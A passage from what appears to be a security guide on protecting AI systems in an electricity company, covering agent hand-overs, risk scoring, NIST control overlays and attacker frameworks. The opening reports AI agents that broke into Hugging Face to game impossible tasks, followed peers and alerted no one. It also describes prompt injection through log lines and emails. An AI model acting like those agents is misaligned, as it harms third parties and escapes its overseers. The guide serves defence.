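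Many of these agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Hugging Face reported that the agents had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. It found no evidence that they had altered its public models.

Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR's search found at most six agents that considered alerting a person, and none did. Agents sometimes restrained each other, though. When one asked the board whether it could email a real researcher for access to data, another objected, and the first dropped the idea.

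It isn't clear how much peers influenced the agents' behaviour. Redwood Research, which took part in METR's investigation, suggests that training models to work under other agents may teach them to comply with and copy their peers, even when those peers misbehave. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so they may have needed little persuasion. Vaid's experiments are better evidence that peers matter, because the researcher decided which agents saw a cheat, but the experiments involved nothing as serious as a break-in.

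OpenAI didn't know at first that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). When Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, it didn't know which model the intruders had used. Agents could also post under any name on the message board, and one triggered an unwanted action by accidentally impersonating another.

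The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the scope of their work and could remove confidential details. They relied heavily on AI agents to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, and METR warns that the agents' summaries may have been too charitable.

### Securing the hand-overs

The company should first draw a diagram of its systems, the data that passes between them and each account's permissions. The diagram must include channels that nobody intended for communication, like the shared service at OpenAI. At the electricity company, the notes field in the crew calendar could be one. To find such channels, testers can use one agent's account to write a harmless marker wherever it has permission, then use another agent's account to look for it.

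Every arrow in the drawing is a boundary. The receiving program should check what arrives there as strictly as if a stranger had sent it. At the boundary between the language model and the isolation agent, the program should pass on only four fields:

| Field | Filled in by | Allowed values |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm number | Detector | A number that the detector has issued |
| Machine | Detector | A machine in the company's inventory |
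| Kind of event | Language model | One of eight categories |
| Advice | Language model | "Isolate" or "ask a person" |

The log lines and the written summary go only to analysts. A planted sentence can't redirect the agent to another machine, because the detector fills in that field. It also can't make an alarm disappear, because "ignore" isn't an allowed value. But it can still change "isolate" to "ask a person", which delays the response. This design needs the second check to run before the language model, because people could handle 109 alarms a day but not 10,000.

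Each agent should sign its requests to other agents with its own identity and key. Ordinary software, not the model, should verify the signature and check whether that agent may make that request. Some agents in the Hugging Face attack began signing their messages, but METR found one that seemed to act on a signed message without checking the signature. Every request should also carry the original alarm number, so investigators can trace a crew booking back to a log line. The software can use the same number to stop a loop, for example by refusing a fourth hand-over for one alarm.

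Finally, the company has to test the whole pipeline as well as its parts. If the detector catches 99 per cent of attacks, the model gives the right advice 95 per cent of the time and the agent carries it out correctly 98 per cent of the time, the pipeline would handle about 92 per cent of attacks correctly (0.99 × 0.95 × 0.98), assuming the errors are independent. The real figure may be lower if staff tested the model on ordinary log lines, because in the pipeline it receives only the lines the detector flags as unusual. Testers should stage an attack with a misleading sentence in a username field, then record whether the agent isolated the right machine, how long it took and how many other machines it cut off.

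They should repeat the test whenever any part changes. If a new version of the detector attaches fifty log lines to each alarm instead of five, outsiders can feed the language model ten times as much text, even though the model and the agent have not changed.

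## Choosing controls and setting priorities across all the systems

The electricity company can't test every system as thoroughly as its alarm pipeline, so it has to decide where to begin. Many protections are the same for every type of system, so the company can put those in place everywhere, then add the few that depend on type.

### Controls that every type needs

The register comes first, because nobody can patch or restrict a system they don't know about. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also put asset management first in an eight-point plan against automated attacks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. Each entry needs an owner who knows whether the system is still in use. When the company retires a system, the owner should delete its accounts, because an old key can keep working after people have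 forgotten the system.

Every system needs its own account with as few permissions as possible. Its administrators should use multifactor authentication that a fake login page can't capture. Supplier contracts should require a fixed version of each model or program, notice before any change, and prompt warning of a break-in. NIST recommends fixed versions and signed files for agents, but both are just as useful for the scheduler's solver.

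Logs should be kept on a separate platform that intruders can't alter, which MeriTalk reports is CISA's advice. They should contain enough of each input to replay a decision, but no passwords or keys. Patching has to cover the rule engine, the solver and the software around each model. A new version of a model is also a kind of patch. It can change the system's answers to every question at once, so staff should rerun their tests before accepting it.

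To recover from an attack, the company needs copies of everything that determines each system's behaviour, including rules, line limits, trained models, training data and an agent's saved notes. If it backed up only the scheduler's program, it could restore the solver but wouldn't know which line limits to trust. Staff also need to have practised a way of working without each system while they repair it.

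### What each type adds

| Type | Added control | Test | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based system | A second person approves every rule and exclusion | For each rule, one case that should trigger it and a similar one that shouldn't | A rule stops triggering, or a case matches no rule |
| Optimiser | Limits outside the solver, based on independent measurements | Enter a false line limit in a test copy and see whether the separate checks catch it | A limit changes with no weather or maintenance record |
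| Predictor or detector | Checks on new data before each retraining | Staged attacks, and data newer than the training data | An old version of the model flags events that the new one ignores |
| Search or recommendation | Approved sources, and a permission check at every query | Log in as a new contractor and search for "password" | A page less than a week old enters the top five |
| Language model | Access only to the record the task concerns, and no outside links or images | Emails with harmless planted instructions, which testers revise after each failure | An answer contains a link or account number unrelated to the question |
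| Code generator | An approved-package list | Log in as one customer and request another's bill | The code requests a package nobody has examined |
| Image, voice or video generator | A person checks each item before publication | Try to publish a false safety message from an ordinary staff account | A published recording matches no approved notice |
| Agent | Short-lived credentials, and limits that the receiving system enforces | Whole jobs with a planted instruction, counting the tool calls that go through | Several orders arrive just below the spending limit |
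| Connected systems | A fixed set of fields at each hand-over | Plant a sentence in the first system's input and follow it to the last | The same alarm number keeps coming back |

A system with several components, as the scheduler has, needs several rows. Somebody also has to receive each warning. If an alert about a changed line limit goes to a mailbox that nobody reads at night, the company won't learn of the change until morning.

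The table leaves out tools that criminals run, so the accounts department still needs its call-back rule.

### Choosing what to examine first

The following screening method is an invented illustration, not a published standard. It uses three concerns from the four sorting questions, which are who can write, what happens without approval and how serious that is. It scores each concern from 1 to 3, then multiplies the scores.

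| Score | Who can write to the inputs | What the output can do before approval | How hard that is to undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only authorised staff and protected equipment | Nothing beyond advice or drafts for staff | Takes minutes and costs little |
| 2 | Customers, contractors and others the company can identify | Gives information to outsiders, or hides something from staff | Takes days or loses some money |
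| 3 | Anyone | Spends money, changes access or controls equipment | Takes months or is impossible |

The method multiplies the scores because the dangers depend on each other. A stranger's influence over a system matters less if the system can't act without approval.

The help-desk model reads emails from anyone, but it only drafts replies, and a clerk can delete a bad draft in seconds. It scores 3 × 1 × 1 = 3. If the company lets it reset customers' passwords, a stranger could use an email to take over a customer's account. Staff would need time to return the account to its owner and reverse any changes, so the score rises to 3 × 3 × 2 = 18, even though the model and its inputs are the same.

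| System | Who can write | Unapproved effect | Undo | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair agent | 3 | 3 | 2 | 18 |
| Help-desk model that can reset passwords | 3 | 3 | 2 | 18 |
| Customer assistant | 3 | 2 | 3 | 18 |
| Scheduler | 2 | 3 | 2 | 12 |
| Detector | 3 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| Document search | 2 | 2 | 3 | 12 |
| Voice generator | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Help-desk model that only drafts | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
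| Code generator | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Switching adviser | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Scoring the systems exposes two mistakes in the register. It lists customers as the least trusted people who can write to the detector's logs, but strangers can too, through failed logins. It also lists "Nothing" as what the document search can change before approval, which overlooks the contractor who finds a file of gate codes. If a search from a contractor's account shows that the permissions work, the score for document search falls from 12 to 2. That test takes an afternoon, so it is worth doing early.

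The help-desk model's low score also depends on the clerk's mail program blocking outside images. If the program loads them, an injected instruction could leak customer data, as in EchoLeak, and the score would be 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 even if the model can't reset passwords.

Connected systems need a score for the whole chain. By itself, the isolation agent might score 1 × 3 × 1 = 3, but strangers can influence it through the logs, so the pipeline scores 3 × 3 × 1 = 9.

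#### Are the numbers too precise?

A statistician would object to multiplying these scores because they are ranks, and nothing shows that a 3 is three times as bad as a 1. The numbers chosen for the levels can also change the order of the results. With levels of 1, 2 and 3, the voice generator scores 4 and the code generator scores 3. If the company numbered the levels 1, 2 and 5, the voice generator would still score 4, but the code generator would score 5.

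Individual scores are debatable too. An intruder who takes over a customer's account may read private bills before staff notice, and nobody can undo that. On this view, the model that resets passwords should score 3 on the last question, for a total of 27.

The objection is correct, so the company shouldn't divide its security budget in proportion to the scores or treat a 4 as meaningfully worse than a 3. It can still use them to choose which systems to examine first, and for that purpose it doesn't matter whether the password-resetting model scores 18 or 27.

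If a system could cause a catastrophe, that should override its score. The switching adviser scores only 1, but if an operator follows bad advice, a fallen line could stay live while a crew works beside it. The voice generator scores only 4, but callers could hear from a false recording that such a line is safe to touch. The company should examine both systems along with those that score 18.

The scores also leave out how likely an attack is and how well the existing defences work. A better filter for injected instructions would leave the password-resetting model's score at 18. Requiring a clerk to approve each reset would bring it back to 3, as long as the clerk checks who is asking. The method therefore favours limits on what a system can do over attempts to control the model's behaviour. This bias is reasonable for a first look, but the company still needs test results to choose between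 two suppliers.

### How NIST adapts controls to a type

NIST's control overlays start from SP 800-53, the agency's general catalogue of security controls. An overlay can select controls, change them, add guidance and set values such as how often to run a scan. NIST says the overlays are optional.

NIST's method is to describe a use case, assess its cybersecurity risks, look for gaps between those risks and the existing controls, and select and adapt controls to fill the gaps. For predictive AI, NIST matches the attacks in its catalogue of attacks on machine learning with controls from SP 800-53.

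The company can apply the same steps to a type that NIST hasn't covered, such as the switching adviser. The use case is advice on which breakers to open after a fault. One risk is that a broken sensor makes the adviser look for damage on the wrong stretch of line. Password rules and change records leave a gap because they don't address this risk. The company can adapt SP 800-53's existing control for checking input to require the value "unknown" for a missing reading.

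NIST assumes the standard set of controls for moderate-impact systems, where a failure would do serious harm but not severe or catastrophic harm. That level may be too low for a scheduler that can overload a power line. NIST plans to revisit the assumption, but until then the company should start from the stricter set for high-impact systems.

#### Planned volumes and missed dates

NIST plans to publish the overlays in five volumes:

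| Volume | Subject |
|---|---|
| NISTIR 8605 | Overview and method |
| NISTIR 8605A | Using and fine-tuning predictive AI |
| NISTIR 8605B | Adapting and using generative AI |
| NISTIR 8605C | Controls for AI developers |
| NISTIR 8605D | Single agents and multi-agent systems |

NIST first aimed to issue a public draft for one use case early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025. In January 2026, it published an outline for predictive AI and planned full drafts of 8605 and 8605A by the end of June. It was still writing both in May. On 20 October, the project page listed only a concept paper from August 2025 and the January outline.

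NIST has said it will finish all five volumes in 2027 if it has the resources. The agent volume is planned last, although people have asked most urgently for guidance on agents. The company shouldn't wait for it before restricting the repair agent. It can set the limits on orders and credentials without a new standard and compare them with the finished volume later.

### How much should type matter?

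NIST maintains that the controls for AI systems will largely resemble those for other software. The January outline supports this. All eleven of its sample controls come from the existing catalogue, and five are already in the standard set that NIST assumes. NIST added explanations to all eleven and set a value for one, but didn't change the wording of any requirement. The overlap is partly a result of the method, since anyone who starts from a catalogue will find most of their controls there. NIST did ask reviewers to suggest controls that the catalogue lacks.

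The same question came up in the draft Cyber AI Profile, which goes through the outcomes in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework one by one. One outcome, for example, is that an organisation manages the identities and credentials of its users and services. After receiving more than 1,400 comments, NIST considered three ways to say more about agents:

- Write a separate section on agents. NIST thought this would be harder to connect with the rest of the document and harder to apply.
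- Add points about agents to every outcome. NIST thought this would give agents too much weight compared with other types of AI.
- Add points only to the outcomes where agents make the most difference. NIST preferred this, because agents don't affect every outcome equally and readers had liked the draft's structure.

NIST's examples of possible additions cover 30 topics. Most, such as short-lived credentials, supplier checks and tamper-resistant logs, would suit any program that holds a password. Defences against injected instructions are among the few that would be out of place in guidance for payroll software.

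Many in the industry also want to build on existing frameworks. Two groups run by the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law supported a profile based on the Cybersecurity Framework. According to CISA's summary, the joint guidance on agents also recommends fitting agents into existing frameworks.

#### The case for more specific guidance

Some commenters on the draft wanted the separate section. A related consultation on agent security drew more than 500 responses, and *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026) summarises more than 80 substantive ones. These describe agents as different in kind from both ordinary software and chatbots, because agents combine unpredictable reasoning, delegated authority, lasting memory and many actions at machine speed. Even so, the most common request was for NIST to add material on agents to its existing frameworks.

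The two sides are therefore closer than they seem. Most of the filers want more detail about agents, but not a new system of rules. Many also sell products for securing agents, and Wallsten and Oh Lam warn that a firm whose design becomes the standard could gain a lasting advantage. Voluntary guidance can also create this advantage, because courts, insurers and government buyers may treat it as the measure of reasonable care.

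Another reason for more specific advice is that an agent mixes instructions with data and may use the same credentials for every request, as *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) points out. A mail service then can't distinguish a message the user requested from one prompted by a planted document, and an access control that checks only the account would allow both.

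Other researchers use the same weaknesses to argue for traditional security. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) treats agent security as a branch of computer security and recommends separating instructions from data, limiting permissions and tracking where information flows. It predicts that these measures will stop a large share of attacks, but only after researchers solve several open problems. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) explains that such limits help because an attacker who hijacks a model gains nothing if the surrounding system refuses the action. But it warns that fixed rules designed for predictable programs don't suit agents well.

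Incident response is a harder case for NIST's position. Response plans written for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete" when organisations apply them to AI, according to a NIST report that MeriTalk quotes. Anthropic and Microsoft similarly argued in the agent consultation that existing definitions of an incident don't fit an authorised agent that causes harm.

NIST is probably right about which controls to choose, but its critics are right that a control's name doesn't tell a team enough about what to do. For the switching adviser, checking the input means marking a missing sensor reading, while for a recruitment system it means restricting file formats. For a language model, checking the input can't reliably remove an instruction, so the control has to limit what the model can do. A team that ticked "input validation" for all three could leave the language model almost unprotected.

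NIST considered replacing the draft's priorities with ratings of how much the AI-specific needs for each outcome differ from traditional ones, which would have helped here. But it preferred to have no ratings at all. It was also reviewing the meaning of the draft's phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply", which doesn't specify the practices.

### When attackers have agents too

Attackers now use agentic offensive frameworks, programs in which language models run several stages of a break-in. Many of these frameworks began as tools for authorised security testing. CISA's alert *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (November 2026) reports numerous incidents involving them at US government bodies and critical infrastructure organisations. CISA found that the frameworks increase the speed and scale of attacks but don't change the techniques attackers use or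 the vulnerabilities they target.

Google reached a similar conclusion, and the NCSC says the frameworks mostly exploit basic weaknesses such as default or leaked passwords. This is good evidence for putting the common controls in place first, but much weaker evidence on whether AI systems need controls of their own, because CISA was describing attackers' tools, not the kinds of system they attack. An attacker whose framework finds the repair agent's key on an exposed server can order parts without any prompt injection, but closing that server won't protect the agent from instructions planted in a fault report.

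The finding may also become outdated. Today's attack frameworks sacrifice stealth for speed, so investigators may be seeing mainly the attacks that are easiest to detect. Google expects stealth to increase and fully autonomous attacks to appear within three to six months of its mid-November report, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse and concluded that the ability to coordinate an attack now distinguishes dangerous users better than technical skill does. It says the shared frameworks that defenders use to describe attacks will also have to change. The accounts date from before March 2026 and belong only to people Anthropic caught using its own models.

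#### What speed changes

Faster attacks change which defences are good enough, even if the techniques stay the same. The FBI said in Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Launches Countershift to Combat AI-Driven Cyber-Attacks* (2026) that some attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. If the electricity company reviews its alerts at nine each morning, an intruder who starts at six in the evening has 15 hours before the next review. Even an hourly review could be too slow, because the security firm Elastic found that attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the first infection.

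Detection alone doesn't solve this. Security researcher Florian Roth points out in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* that an alert can arrive in seconds while the decision to take a production system offline takes an hour. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, lists approval chains that need a person's signature among the hardest gaps to close.

That seems to conflict with the advice to make agents wait for approval, but the company can make some decisions in advance. The isolation agent can already cut off office computers without asking. Cutting off control-room computers still needs a person's approval, so the company should name someone on every shift who has the authority to decide.

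#### What scale changes

Skilled attackers used to concentrate on valuable targets because their time was scarce. Roth argues that agents remove this limit because they can search an organisation's old websites, forgotten connections and custom software with little effort. A regional electricity company can no longer assume it is too obscure to be a target.

This also makes the lowest score in the screening method less reliable. The switching adviser scores 1 for who can write to its inputs because only authorised staff and protected equipment should be able to. If an old test server still has a password for the rule file, anyone who breaks into that server can change the rules. Roth recommends requiring a reason for every open port, plug-in, long-lived credential and supplier connection. The company can probably start most cheaply with the servers and accounts that are not accounted for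 in the register.
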